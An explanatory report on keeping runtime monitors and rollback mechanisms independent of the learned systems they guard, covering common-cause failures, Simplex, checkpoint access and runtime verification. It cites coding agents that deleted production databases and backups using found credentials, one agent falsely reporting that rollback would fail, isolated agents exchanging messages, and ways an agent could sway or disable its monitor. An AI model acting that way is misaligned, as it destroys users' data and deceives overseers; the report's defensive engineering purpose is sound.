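# Independence of runtime monitors and rollback mechanisms from the systems they guard

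## What monitors and rollback do, and what it means for them to be independent

A runtime monitor is a program or device that watches another system while it runs and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A rollback mechanism saves copies of a system's state and returns the system to one of them after an alarm. Detection and recovery make up most of what engineers call fault tolerance. Long-running scientific and telecommunications programs depended on both well before anyone attached them to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

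Language-model agents and the perception software of self-driving vehicles are learned systems, and nobody can prove in advance that they will behave correctly. One established approach is to leave the learned system unchanged and put a simpler system around it. Lui Sha pioneered this approach for control systems under the name Simplex (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, *Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). In Simplex, an unverified, high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simple, verifiable one takes over when the system approaches an unsafe region.

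In this report, the guarded system is the learned system and its surrounding software. The guard is the monitor together with whatever acts on its alarm, which may be a stop, a rollback or a simpler substitute. A guard is useful only when the guarded system goes wrong, so designers place it outside that system and call it independent.

### A customer database

A company might use a software agent to maintain its customer database. A language model reads incoming forms and e-mails, and a surrounding program turns the model's output into database commands. The database server saves a snapshot every five minutes. A monitor reads the agent's commands and compares the database with the company's order records.

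In training, the model learned a bad rule: two records with the same name and town belong to one person. That rule is a fault. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, which defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the delivered service departs from correct service.

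The bad rule can lie dormant for months. Then, at 10:02 one morning, a second Maria Keller from Leeds signs up, and the agent merges her record with the existing one. The merged record is the error. The failure occurs at 10:08, when the company e-mails one woman's invoice to the other. Many errors never cause a failure. If a clerk had happened to re-enter both records at 10:06, no customer would have noticed anything.

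The monitor raises its alarm at 10:12, when it finds an invoice address that does not match the order. The ten minutes since the merge are the detection latency. Each snapshot is a checkpoint, a saved copy of state from which the system can restart. The 10:05 and 10:10 checkpoints both contain the merged record, so they hold corrupted state, which a fault-free run would not have produced. Restoring the newest clean checkpoint, from 10:00, discards twelve minutes of good work on other customers.

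Finer-grained saving helps a little. Railway, a company that hosts databases, offers point-in-time recovery, which restores a database to any moment in an archive window, not just to the snapshot times. That would recover the work done between 10:00 and 10:02, provided somebody knows to choose 10:02.

While staff sort this out, a fallback removes the agent's write access and has a clerk handle new registrations, but the invoice stays in the wrong inbox.

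The second example is a vehicle that uses learned perception software to find obstacles. A separate detector, built on classical geometry, searches LiDAR (laser range scanner) readings for obstacles the learned software missed. In Perception Simplex, the design that Bansal and colleagues extend, the vehicle falls back to a full stop after such a miss.

### The layers, and where a guard can sit

A guard's position in the stack determines which faults can affect it and which it could detect. The table goes from the bottom of the stack to the top, using the database agent as the example.

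| Layer | What it contains | A possible fault | A guard that can sit there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Processors, memory, disks | A memory cell flips a bit | Error-correcting memory; a timer that restarts a frozen machine |
| Operating system | Processes, files, permissions | A driver overwrites another program's memory | Permission checks; snapshots of a whole virtual machine |
| Machine-learning framework | The libraries that carry out the model's arithmetic | A routine returns slightly wrong numbers | Range checks on numerical results |
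| Model weights and context | The trained parameters, and the text the model is working from | The bad rule about namesakes | A checksum on the weights file; a second model that reviews outputs |
| Agent software | The program that issues commands and keeps the task list | A retry loop runs one command twice | A rule check on each command before it runs; checkpoints of the task list |
| Outside world | Customers, mail and payment providers | A partner company supplies wrong addresses | Limits and delays that the other party enforces |

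Agent products save state at different levels. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems that checkpoint and restore agents and classified them by recovery boundary, the set of state that a rollback restores. LangGraph, a library for building agent workflows, saves the conversation, intermediate results and pending steps. Cline, a coding agent, snapshots the project's files and lets users restore the files, the task history or both. E2B, which rents out isolated cloud machines, saves a machine's file system and memory, including its running processes.

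Even the widest of these recovery boundaries leaves out some changes, such as a payment or a sent message. Rollback does not undo these changes, which are called external effects. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, gives the examples of a printer, which cannot take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine, which cannot recover money it has handed out. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on attacks that exploit agent rollback, treats the external effects of agents as the same classic problem.

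Whether the customer database counts as "outside" also depends on where the boundary is drawn. A LangGraph checkpoint would not restore it. The five-minute snapshots restore only the database, so after a rollback to 10:00 the model's context may still contain the statement that the two Kellers are one customer, and the agent may merge them again.

A fault above the recovery layer lies in the software whose state the mechanism saves, and a fault below it lies in the software or hardware on which the mechanism runs. In conventional software, faults above the recovery layer usually end up in checkpoints more often than faults below it. For the database snapshots, the bad rule about namesakes is a fault above the recovery layer, and the server saves it along with everything else the agent writes.

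### Four meanings of "independent"

Designers use the word for at least four properties, and each needs its own evidence.

A guard runs separately if it has its own process, machine or power supply, so that if either the guard or the guarded system crashes, the other keeps working. It has separate inputs if its information doesn't pass through the guarded system or come from the same sensors and records. It is separate in design if different people built it, using different methods or training data, which Avižienis and colleagues call design diversity. It fails independently, statistically, if it is no more likely to be wrong on cases the guarded system gets wrong than on other cases.

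A safety argument that multiplies two small failure rates relies on statistical independence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent gets 1 merge in 100 wrong and the monitor misjudges 2 in 100 overall. If they fail independently, the monitor also misjudges about 2% of the agent's wrong merges, and its coverage (the share of failures it detects in time) can be as high as 98%. If both tend to fail on namesakes, the monitor might misjudge 60% of the wrong merges and still misjudge only 2% of all merges, and an architecture diagram would not show the difference.

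Running a monitor separately from the agent does not make its errors statistically independent of the agent's. Suppose the monitor runs on its own server in another building but uses the same language model to check each merge. The server will keep running if the agent crashes, but the model will approve the Keller merge for the same reason it proposed it. Avižienis and colleagues observe that identical copies suit physical faults, assuming hardware components fail independently, but that design faults that recur reliably call for separate designs. A wrongly learned rule is much more like a design fault than a physical one.

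Backups can have the same weakness. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's production database at Railway with a single request. According to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the backups sat on the same storage volume as the live data, so one deletion removed both. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's later account that the agent had found an access token covering the customer's whole account, and that the deletion cascaded so that the backups appeared unavailable. Railway, which also keeps disaster copies offsite, has since recovered the data, so Jacobs's earlier report of months of lost records is out of date. In both accounts, one request reached both the data and the customer's ordinary means of restoring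 it.

Separate inputs are not enough either. If the agent reads e-mails and the monitor reads payment records from a different company, they can still make the same mistake. A monitor that looks up payments by name and town finds Maria Keller of Leeds paying for both accounts and confirms the merge, because it shares the agent's assumption that a matching name and town identify one person. In the vehicle, thick fog degrades both a camera and a LiDAR, even though they are different instruments.

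Independent monitors and rollback mechanisms are still worth insisting on, because a guard that gets its information from the system it guards provides little protection. In July 2025, an agent from Replit deleted user Jason Lemkin's production database and then reported that rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) wrote that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but in his own post, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he wrote that the rollback worked. On either version, the agent's report was false, and a recovery procedure that relied on it would have stopped before recovering the data.

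Separate design fails in a subtler way when both systems follow the same flawed specification. Suppose one firm builds the agent, another builds the monitor, and the two share no code, data or staff. Both work from the customer's written policy, which requires the deletion of accounts that have been inactive for two years. The customer forgot to exempt accounts with unpaid invoices, so the agent deletes them and the monitor approves, each exactly as specified. This is still a failure under the definition of Avižienis and colleagues, in which a service also fails when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

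Bansal and colleagues draw the vehicle's software as a graph whose arrows show which function depends on which, and call two functions independent if no directed path connects them. This is reasonable for their purpose, since they want to know whether a fault in one function can spread to the other. But two functions that are independent in this sense can still fail at the same time if they share a source. Lane detection and obstacle detection, for example, count as independent although both use the same sensor data, so a fault in that data could spoil both results.

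Avižienis and colleagues define related faults as faults with a common cause. When related faults produce errors that the detection mechanism cannot tell apart, the result is a common-mode failure. A system lacks what they call "failure independence coverage" if it has common-mode failures where its designers assumed failures would be independent.

### Intact data and correct data

The Keller merge is hard to catch from outside because the merged record looks valid, which has little to do with where the monitor runs. When a storage system writes a block of data, it computes a short number from the block, called a checksum. It computes the number again on reading and reports damage if the two differ. This catches a failing disk or a truncated file, but the merged record was wrong before the storage system received it, so the checksum matches. Every field has the right type, every invoice points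 to a customer who exists, and the snapshot restores without error. The data are intact, in that nothing has altered them since the agent wrote them, but they are incorrect because the agent combined the records of two different people named Maria Keller.

A case on Railway's support forum shows the gap. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for help after a database command destroyed the tables holding a business's bookings, customers and financial records. The reply was that the storage volume was "intact and working as expected". The safeguards that cover deletion of a whole volume did not apply because the command was valid SQL, the language programs use to communicate with databases. Railway had nothing to roll back to because the customer had not made or switched on any backups. It is unclear from the thread whether a person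 or an agent issued the command, but the storage layer would have treated it the same way in either case.

Authorisation checks have the same blind spot. The request that deleted the PocketOS volume carried a valid token, and Abdelwahab explains that Railway's interface honoured it as it would any other valid request. In response, Railway now delays deletions through that interface by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions on its dashboard. The delay is robust because it doesn't depend on judging whether a deletion is wise, but it helps only if somebody notices the deletion within those 48 hours.

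Classical rollback mostly avoided this difficulty. The protocols that Elnozahy and colleagues survey assume fail-stop failures, in which a process loses its working memory and halts. Halting makes the failure detectable and prevents further writes, so the last checkpoint is presumably good. But a language model that has mistakenly merged two customers' records continues to the next form, and later snapshots include the error.

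To do better, the guard needs information about what the data mean, for instance that one person cannot have two dates of birth. The convenient sources of that information (the same records, the same written policy, a similar model) are the ones the guarded system already uses. Anyone designing or judging such a guard therefore has to ask whether a layer outside the learned system can avoid saving corrupted state that looks as well formed as any other, and how far that layer can be independent of the faults it must detect.

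## Finding the causes of failure that guard and guarded system share

One fault can defeat both a system and its guard in two ways. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the car safety standard ISO 26262, distinguishes cascading failures, in which one component fails and makes another fail, from common cause failures, in which a single event or root cause makes both fail directly. If the database agent fills a disk and the monitor stops because it logs to the same disk, the failure has cascaded. If the agent and monitor both follow a policy that treats name and town as proof of identity, that policy is a common cause of failure.

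Comparing the outputs of two components reveals a shared cause of failure only if that cause affects them differently. ISO gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state when they differ by 5 °C or more. If one cause makes both readings wrong by nearly the same amount, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system keeps using a false temperature.

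### Drawing the dependency graph

The search for shared causes needs a drawing of the whole system, guard included.

1. Draw a node for each component of the guarded system and of the guard, including the alarm channel, the fallback and the checkpoint store.
2. Add what those components run on and what they came from: processors, power supplies, libraries, training data, written requirements, and the people who operate them.
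3. Draw an arrow from X to Y wherever a fault in X could stop Y or make it wrong.
4. Trace the arrows backwards from the model and list every node on the way. Do the same from the monitor, and mark every node that appears on both lists. Repeat this for the fallback and the checkpoint store.
5. For each marked node, decide whether to separate it (give the guard its own), check it (add a test that would reveal its failure) or accept it.

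If the monitor depends on the model it guards, a failure in the model can spread to the monitor, so this dependency deserves attention first.

Designers can automate part of the drawing. *ALFRED* (2021) is a method for analysing systems built in layers. When the designer records that a function depends on a memory chip and a processor, the function inherits every failure mode of both, so the designer doesn't have to draw the flow of information between the layers.

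Duplicates are easier to miss, because a system diagram shows no arrow between two copies of one program. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) describes a way to search for them in nuclear plants. The analyst builds a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to one unwanted event, here a reactor failing to shut down. Wherever components share the same maker, software and function, the analyst adds an event in which they all fail together. *Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (2022) traces the main common causes of failure in a reactor's indication system to two redundant divisions that lacked diversity in software and hardware. The original designers had relied on other systems as diverse backups.

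The equivalent for a learned system is an agent and a monitor that run the same language model under different instructions. The shared model then needs its own node, with arrows to the agent and the monitor.

Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from an automotive software project, is useful for step 2. It covers libraries, the operating system and configuration data, as well as development by the same people, with the same tools, or in the same social and cultural context. It counts a library as shared only if both the function and its safety mechanism use it, which keeps the list manageable.

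For the customer database, the marked nodes might look like this.

| Shared node | How one fault could reach both | A reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Agent and monitor both match customers by name and town | Separate: the monitor matches by the payment provider's customer number |
| Training data | The agent's model and a reviewing model learned from similar examples, with few namesakes among them | Check: try both on a collection of known namesakes |
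| Specification | The deletion policy omits the exemption for unpaid invoices | Check: someone who did not write the policy lists outcomes the company would never want |
| Libraries | One address-parsing library drops flat numbers | Separate the parser; accept a widely used networking library |
| Host and power | A power cut stops both | Accept, if the agent cannot write while the monitor is down |
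| Checkpoint storage | Snapshots sit on the live database's volume | Separate |
| Credentials | One access token can delete both the data and the snapshots | Separate |
| Operators | One engineer updates agent and monitor on the same afternoon | Separate: stagger the updates and have a second person approve them |

Whether a guard can share a host and power supply with the system it guards depends on what happens when both stop. An hour without edits to a database does little harm, but a vehicle that loses its learned software and its safety detector at motorway speed still has to brake, so its fallback needs its own power supply.

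A check must not depend on the component it tests. One check that covers several possible shared causes of failure is to submit two invented customers with the same name and town every week and see whether the monitor raises an alarm when someone merges their records. This tests the monitor's inputs, rules and alarm channel together, but it finds only the kind of fault that someone thought to imitate.

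Accepted nodes still belong in the safety argument, because even a rare shared cause can account for most joint failures. As an invented example, if guard and guarded system each fail independently in 1 case in 100, both fail together in 1 in 10,000. Adding a shared cause that makes both fail in 1 case in 1,000 raises the joint failure rate to about 11 in 10,000. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point in general terms and recommends that protection channels differ in the physical quantity they measure, their technology, their signal path or their power source.

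Operators may deserve the closest scrutiny. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, analysed historical railway safety data and found that operational factors contributed most to common cause failures. The defences in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, concentrate instead on design.

### Which learned outputs a guard can use

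Designers sometimes want to add a dependency. The geometric detector in Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may stop the vehicle for an object in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues propose giving it the lane boundaries that the learned software finds. They work out which learned outputs a safety layer can use without losing its guarantee.

In their model, each function is either faulty or not, and a fault spreads along each arrow from one function to another with some probability. They sort the learned functions by their relation to the learned obstacle detector, which the safety layer covers. Upstream functions, such as preprocessing, feed the detector, and downstream functions, such as a planner, depend on it. Lane detection counts as independent because no path leads from it to obstacle detection or back.

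In Perception Simplex, Bansal and colleagues assume that the safety detector never produces a fault within the range for which engineers have verified it. Under this assumption, a missed obstacle alone never causes the planner to fail, because the safety detector always catches it.

Suppose a designer now feeds the safety detector from the same preprocessing stage as the learned detector, and both the preprocessing and the learned detector are faulty. In this invented example, the learned detector's fault reaches the planner with probability 0.8, and the preprocessing fault reaches the safety detector with probability 0.5. The planner fails when both happen, so the probability of failure rises from 0 to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Bansal and colleagues prohibit upstream links for this reason. The figure applies only when both functions are already faulty, which is realistic because bad preprocessing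 is one of the likelier causes of a missed obstacle.

The outcome is different with lane detection. Their theorem covers the case in which the obstacle detector is faulty and lane detection is correct, so the new arrow into the safety detector starts at a correct function and carries no fault. The probability of failure therefore stays at zero, as in Perception Simplex.

The theorem does not cover the case in which both are faulty, although the paper gives formulas for it. Suppose a lane fault reaches the planner directly with probability 0.3, an unchecked obstacle fault reaches it with probability 0.8, and a lane fault misleads the safety detector with probability 0.5. The learned software alone fails with probability 0.86, Perception Simplex with probability 0.30, and Synergistic Simplex with probability 0.58. With these values, Synergistic Simplex is nearly twice as likely to fail as Perception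 Simplex, though Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal. The true size of the added risk depends on how easily a lane error misleads the safety detector, which they did not measure.

They also exclude downstream functions, because feeding the planner's output back to the safety detector would create a loop, which their model cannot represent.

Information can also travel from the safety layer to the learned software, which causes less trouble. When the learned software proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the violated constraint and requests a new proposal. It then checks the new proposal and overrides it if it is also unsafe. Because the safety layer checks every proposal, the guarantee holds as long as the checking procedure is sound and a safe action is always available.

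### The driving simulations and their assumptions

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in CARLA, a driving simulator, on roads with no other traffic, in daylight and clear weather. They compared three systems: the learned driving model TransFuser++ on its own, the same model with Perception Simplex, and the same model with the lane link added. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the model's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each system drove ten times in each of two experiments, for a total of 60 runs.

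When the obstacle was in the vehicle's own lane, the learned model collided in every run. The two guarded systems never collided, but they also never finished the route, because a run ended once the vehicle had made an emergency stop.

No system collided when the obstacle was in an adjacent lane. The learned model finished all ten routes. Perception Simplex finished one because it kept stopping for the obstacle, which was not in its way. The version with lane information finished seven. That version braked for obstacles in its own lane, eased off the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignored the rest.

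Because TransFuser++ cannot accept constraints, the researchers tested the safety layer's feedback separately, in the nuPlan simulator. The vehicle replanned in time and finished 29 of 39 runs there. No experiment combined both directions in one vehicle.

These results support the claim that lane information prevents needless stops. They provide almost no evidence about whether the link is safe, because Bansal and colleagues assumed correct lane detection throughout and injected no lane faults. They also assumed that obstacles are either stationary or vehicles moving away, and they left sensor failures to other methods.

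The safety detector uses LiDAR, and TransFuser++ uses cameras and LiDAR, so a LiDAR failure degrades both. This shared cause existed before anyone added the lane link, but the sensor assumption hides it. Tracing the arrows backwards would immediately identify the LiDAR.

It would also expose a gap in the rule against upstream links. The rule bars a direct link from camera processing to the safety detector, but a camera fault can still reach the detector through lane detection, because lane and obstacle detection share sensor data. In the experiments, one trained network produced both the lane and obstacle outputs, so a fault in any layers they share would affect both. A stricter test would let the safety detector use a learned output only if that output shares no dependencies with the obstacle detector, or if something else checks the shared dependencies.

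Bansal and colleagues defend the lane assumption by arguing that a vehicle with faulty lane detection is already in danger of drifting into other traffic, whatever the safety layer does. They compare lane detection to the brakes, which every Simplex designer assumes will work. The comparison is weak because engineers can test brakes against a specification, while lane detection is a learned function, the kind of component whose failures the safety layer is meant to guard against.

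The paper also claims that faulty lane detection introduces no new failure modes compared with Perception Simplex, which seems inconsistent with its own formulas. Suppose a lorry has stopped in the vehicle's lane, the learned detector misses it, and lane detection puts the boundary a metre too far to one side. Perception Simplex brakes, because it treats everything in view as critical. The new design may place the lorry in the adjacent lane and only ease off the throttle.

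Bansal and colleagues read ISO 26262 and its aviation counterpart, DO-178C, as prohibiting unverifiable learned outputs in a safety layer, and they want to relax that restriction. They are right that it has a drawback, because a vehicle that stops for every object near its lane is of little use and its owner will be tempted to turn the guard off. But an assessor can confirm that no learned output enters the safety layer by inspecting the connections, whereas confirming that lane detection is correct whenever it matters is as hard as verifying the learned software. Until someone repeats the experiments with lane faults, the safer compromise is to let lane information relax the braking only when a separate source, such as a stored map with satellite positioning, agrees.

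### When the monitor's own measurements are wrong

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) drops the assumption that a monitor's measurements are correct. It considers a mobile network in which a learned controller balances load between cells and a monitor switches control to a verified fallback when a cell nears overload. Some of the monitor's measurements come from customers' handsets, which an attacker can own.

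The central theorem covers monitors that intervene only after the system has left a defined trigger region. Such a monitor can guarantee safety against an attacker who controls *q* measurement channels if and only if the remaining channels still determine the system's state after any 2*q* are removed. For example, if one thermometer reads 20 °C and another reads 90 °C, and either could be false, the monitor cannot determine which is correct. If at most one thermometer is false, a third will match the correct one. Tolerating one false thermometer therefore requires three, so that one is left when any two are removed.

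Al-Eryani simulated an attack on a model network of six cells, with the safe limit for load deviation set at 1. One monitor relied on a single state estimate that fitted the readings, and the attacker could choose which estimate it used. It never raised an alarm, although the true deviation passed the limit at step 16 and reached 52.9. Another monitor checked every state that fitted the readings and acted on the worst one. It handed control to the fallback at step 13, and the deviation peaked at 0.58. However, the attacker can trigger this monitor's fallback at any time by driving the system towards the trigger region.

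Adding trusted channels sharply increased the corruption the monitor could tolerate. With two counters inside the base stations, which handsets cannot forge, it tolerated one corrupted handset channel. With three, it tolerated the corruption of all six handset channels, because the trusted counters alone determined the state. The counters' placement also mattered. In one comparison, two adjacent counters did better than two far apart, though Al-Eryani warns against generalizing, since another network could reverse the result.

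A test in the same paper is relevant to monitors that read what agents write. Five software agents reported on the network, and a monitor scored each by how well its reports matched what the others expected. When one agent was wrong, the monitor cut its trust score from 1.00 to 0.02. But when corrupted measurements misled the agents consistently, each agent faithfully reported the measurements it received, and no score fell below 0.48 even as the network left its safe range.

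These results come from a simplified linear model, and the theorem assumes noiseless measurements and an instant reaction. The attacker also needs to know the network's behaviour exactly. With a 1% error in that knowledge, the monitor detected the attack in 92% of trials. Accidental faults are less likely to combine in a way that evades the monitor, so the 2*q* condition is probably stricter than an ordinary sensor fault requires. The condition is a sensible target when one shared feed can corrupt several readings at once. For example, the database monitor reads names, addresses and order histories from tables the agent can edit, so these count as three corrupted channels. The payment provider's customer number is closer to one of Al-Eryani's trusted counters, because the agent cannot change it.

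### What the standards require

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. It lets a designer split a strict requirement between two redundant components and build each to a lower grade, but only if the components have what ISO calls "sufficient independence". According to ISO's summary, Part 9 of the standard covers this splitting, the criteria for components of different grades to coexist in one system, and the analysis of dependent failures, which include cascading and common cause failures.

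IEC 61508, from which ISO adapted the automotive standard, includes a method for estimating the effect of hardware-related common cause failures (IEC, 2010). As Govardhan Rao explains, engineers answer a checklist about design, implementation and operation, then convert the score into a β-factor, the fraction of failures that come from common causes. The draft of the next edition keeps that focus on hardware (IEC, 2025).

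Field evidence suggests that engineers have often assumed β-factors that are too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed β-factors of 11–20% for equipment such as valves and gas detectors, where an earlier industry handbook had given 5–7%. Govardhan Rao, by contrast, finds that the checklist in IEC 61508 often gives estimates that are too cautious. Both findings can be right, because Hauge and colleagues compared their data with the handbook, not the checklist. They also found that rates varied widely between sites, so a figure from a general table is a poor substitute for examining the installation itself.

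Shared causes probably account for a larger fraction of software failures than of hardware failures. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) estimates this fraction, β, at 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software in a reactor shutdown system. Both estimates come from a scoring scheme rather than observed failures, so the difference between them is more informative than their exact values.

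Systems can be separated without running on different machines. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, notes that older industrial safety systems were typically independent and physically disconnected from ordinary control, while integrated designs are becoming more common. Some now run safety and control functions in the same controller. These designs rely on measures such as separate inputs and outputs, diverse processors and separate safety communications, and an outside body certifies the result. Developers could make a similar case for a monitor that shares a server with its agent, but they would need similar evidence.

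These requirements leave a large gap for learned systems. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) distinguishes hardware and software faults from performance insufficiencies, in which a system works as built but not well enough, for instance when perception misses a pedestrian in fog. Technical measures can often keep a fault in one component from interfering with another. Using different kinds of sensor can reduce the common factors behind performance insufficiencies, but not eliminate them. ISO states that part 9 of ISO 26262 does not address the nominal performance of electronic systems. A team could therefore complete the dependent-failure analysis in ISO 26262 and still have a camera and a LiDAR that both fail in fog.

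### Write access to the monitor and its checkpoints

A guarded system that can alter its guard can defeat it even if the two share no cause of failure. Eclipse S-CORE's checklist includes write access to another component's memory. For an agent, the designer also checks access to files, settings and accounts. The designer lists the parts of the guard (the monitor's program, its thresholds, the alarm channel, the logs, the checkpoints and their retention settings, and the fallback) and records which accounts can change or delete each one.

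The list must include every credential the agent could reach, including any it was not given. In the PocketOS case, the agent used a token it had found. Isolation also needs testing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation that July had exchanged messages and files on a large scale.

The database agent has to be able to change the live data, which affects what future snapshots contain, but it has no reason to be able to change existing snapshots. A backup server under a separate account can log in to the database with read-only access and copy the data out, so that the agent's machine holds no credential for the backup store. The store can also block all deletions until a fixed date, including those by an administrator.

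Retention rules can undermine this protection. If the store keeps only the newest 100 snapshots, taken every five minutes, they cover a little over eight hours. An agent that can request extra snapshots could push out every clean one in minutes, possibly by accident in a retry loop. Keeping snapshots by age prevents this, but the store can then fill up, so the monitor should raise an alarm when a scheduled snapshot fails.

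Agents can also influence a monitor through what it reads. If a second language model reviews each merge along with the agent's explanation, a confident but mistaken explanation may persuade it, even though the agent has no permission to change the monitor. Showing the reviewer only the proposed command and the affected records prevents this. It also withholds context that might have revealed a mistake, so a designer could have the reviewer give a verdict before reading the explanation.

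Before release, staff should use every credential they can find inside the agent's environment to try to break the separation from there, by deleting an old snapshot, raising a threshold and silencing an alarm. If these attempts fail, that shows only that the routes they tried are blocked. A new token or a changed permission can open another route, so staff need to repeat the tests whenever access rights change.

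## Building a monitor that checks stated rules

The most transparent option for a monitor separate from the system it guards is to check rules that people write in advance, such as "never delete an account without a clerk's approval". Runtime verification automatically checks a running system against such rules. It has to cover only the run in progress, unlike a proof, which has to cover everything the system might do.

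### From events to a verdict

Building such a monitor takes four steps, shown here for the database agent.

1. Choose events the monitor can observe. These might be the agent's commands and the clerks' approvals, each with a time and an account number. The model's reasoning is not an event.
2. Write a property over those events: whenever the agent deletes an account, a clerk has approved the deletion of that account within the previous 24 hours.
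3. Compile the property into a monitor. A tool turns it into a small program that remembers only what the property needs, here the time of the latest approval for each account.
4. Feed the monitor each event as it happens and read off a verdict.

In temporal logic, a notation for properties about time, the rule is

□ ∀a ( delete(a) → ◆≤24h approve(a) )

Here □ means "at every moment", ∀a means "for every account a", and ◆≤24h means "at some moment in the past 24 hours". In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used MonPoly, an existing monitor for such formulas, to check a rule of this form against a log they wrote for the test. MonPoly accepted a data export made 12 hours after the customer's consent and reported a violation when the same export was made 48 hours after consent.

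A monitor works from a finite trace, the list of events so far, and the run may continue in many ways. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) therefore uses three verdicts. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation satisfies the property, "violated" if none does, and "not yet known" otherwise. The paper's construction produces a monitor that reports "satisfied" or "violated" at the earliest event that determines the verdict. The verdict for the deletion rule stays "not yet known" until an unapproved deletion occurs, because the agent could always make one later.

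Mistakes often occur at step 1, when software translates raw commands into events. Kekatos and colleagues identified approvals by keywords, including "ack", for "acknowledge". That keyword also matched the names of unrelated tools for Slack, the messaging service. They also counted some read-only lookups as approvals or payments. After they corrected both errors, their rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, up from 61.6%.

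Running a second monitor would not have exposed these errors. On a separate collection of 483 recorded attacks, MonPoly, its formally verified version, and a separately developed monitor all flagged the same 347. Their agreement is good evidence that they evaluate the formula correctly, but all three read the same translated events, so a translation error would affect all of them.

### Properties that a monitor cannot decide or enforce

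A safety property, such as the deletion rule, requires that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite event, and later events can't repair it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every complaint getting a reply.

No monitor can ever determine whether the complaint property holds, because an unanswered complaint may still get a reply, and even if every complaint so far has been answered, a later one may go unanswered forever. Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks call a property monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would allow a verdict. The complaint property is therefore not monitorable. Bauer and colleagues reported that 44% of the formulas they examined likewise could never produce a verdict.

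The practical remedy is to replace "eventually" in a requirement with a deadline. "Every complaint gets a reply within 24 hours" is a safety property, and a monitor with a clock can report a violation as soon as the time runs out. A designer can choose the deadline by asking how long the company can wait.

Detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that a monitor that can only halt a system can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor must decide whether to halt from the events so far. If a bad run never becomes irreparably bad, the monitor cannot halt it without also cutting off runs that would have turned out well.

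Halting also cannot make a good thing happen. If the monitor stops an agent before it answers a complaint, the agent will never answer it, even after the designer adds the 24-hour deadline. To enforce the deadline, the monitor needs a way to get a reply sent, such as passing the complaint to a clerk after 20 hours.

### Simplex and the switching rule

Sha's Simplex architecture, described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), lets the guard act by transferring control from the complex controller to a simple, verified one. A switching rule determines when the transfer happens.

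The rule must switch to the simple controller before the system becomes unsafe, while that controller can still keep it safe. For example, verified brakes cannot stop a fast vehicle in time if it is already two metres from a wall. Bansal and colleagues express this requirement as a condition on a set of states. The system must start in the set, and from any state in the set, the safe action must lead to another state in the set. The switching rule must keep the system in the set.

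For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, the rule depends on stopping distance. Suppose the vehicle travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), starts braking 0.5 s after the alarm, and decelerates at 6 m/s².

- Distance covered before braking starts: 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m
- Distance covered while braking: 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m
- Total: 26.25 m

The alarm must therefore come at least 26.25 m before the obstacle. In general, the distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, for speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking *a*. Because the second term grows with the square of the speed, doubling the speed to 30 m/s raises the distance to 90 m.

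The 26.25 m threshold doesn't allow for the time between sensor readings. In Bansal and colleagues' CARLA tests, the LiDAR took two readings a second, so an obstacle could cross the threshold just after one reading and go undetected for half a second. At 15 m/s, the car travels another 7.5 m in that time. Unless the reaction time already includes this wait, the threshold should be 33.75 m.

Simplex also needs a fallback that is safe in the current situation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of learned systems that control physical machines, points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Similarly, if a guard halts the database agent after it has deleted two old records but before it has written the merged one, the customer has no record. The safe action here is to finish the operation or undo it, and the simple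 controller must be able to do one of these without the agent's help.

### A speed limit set by the detector

Perception Simplex limits the vehicle's speed because a correct stopping distance doesn't help if the detector cannot find the obstacle from that far away. Engineers first prove how far away the geometric detector will find an obstacle of a given height, then cap the speed so that the vehicle can stop within that range.

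Bansal and colleagues give the condition as *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *y* is the obstacle's height, *x* is its distance, and *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the detection algorithm. A taller obstacle meets the condition at a greater distance.

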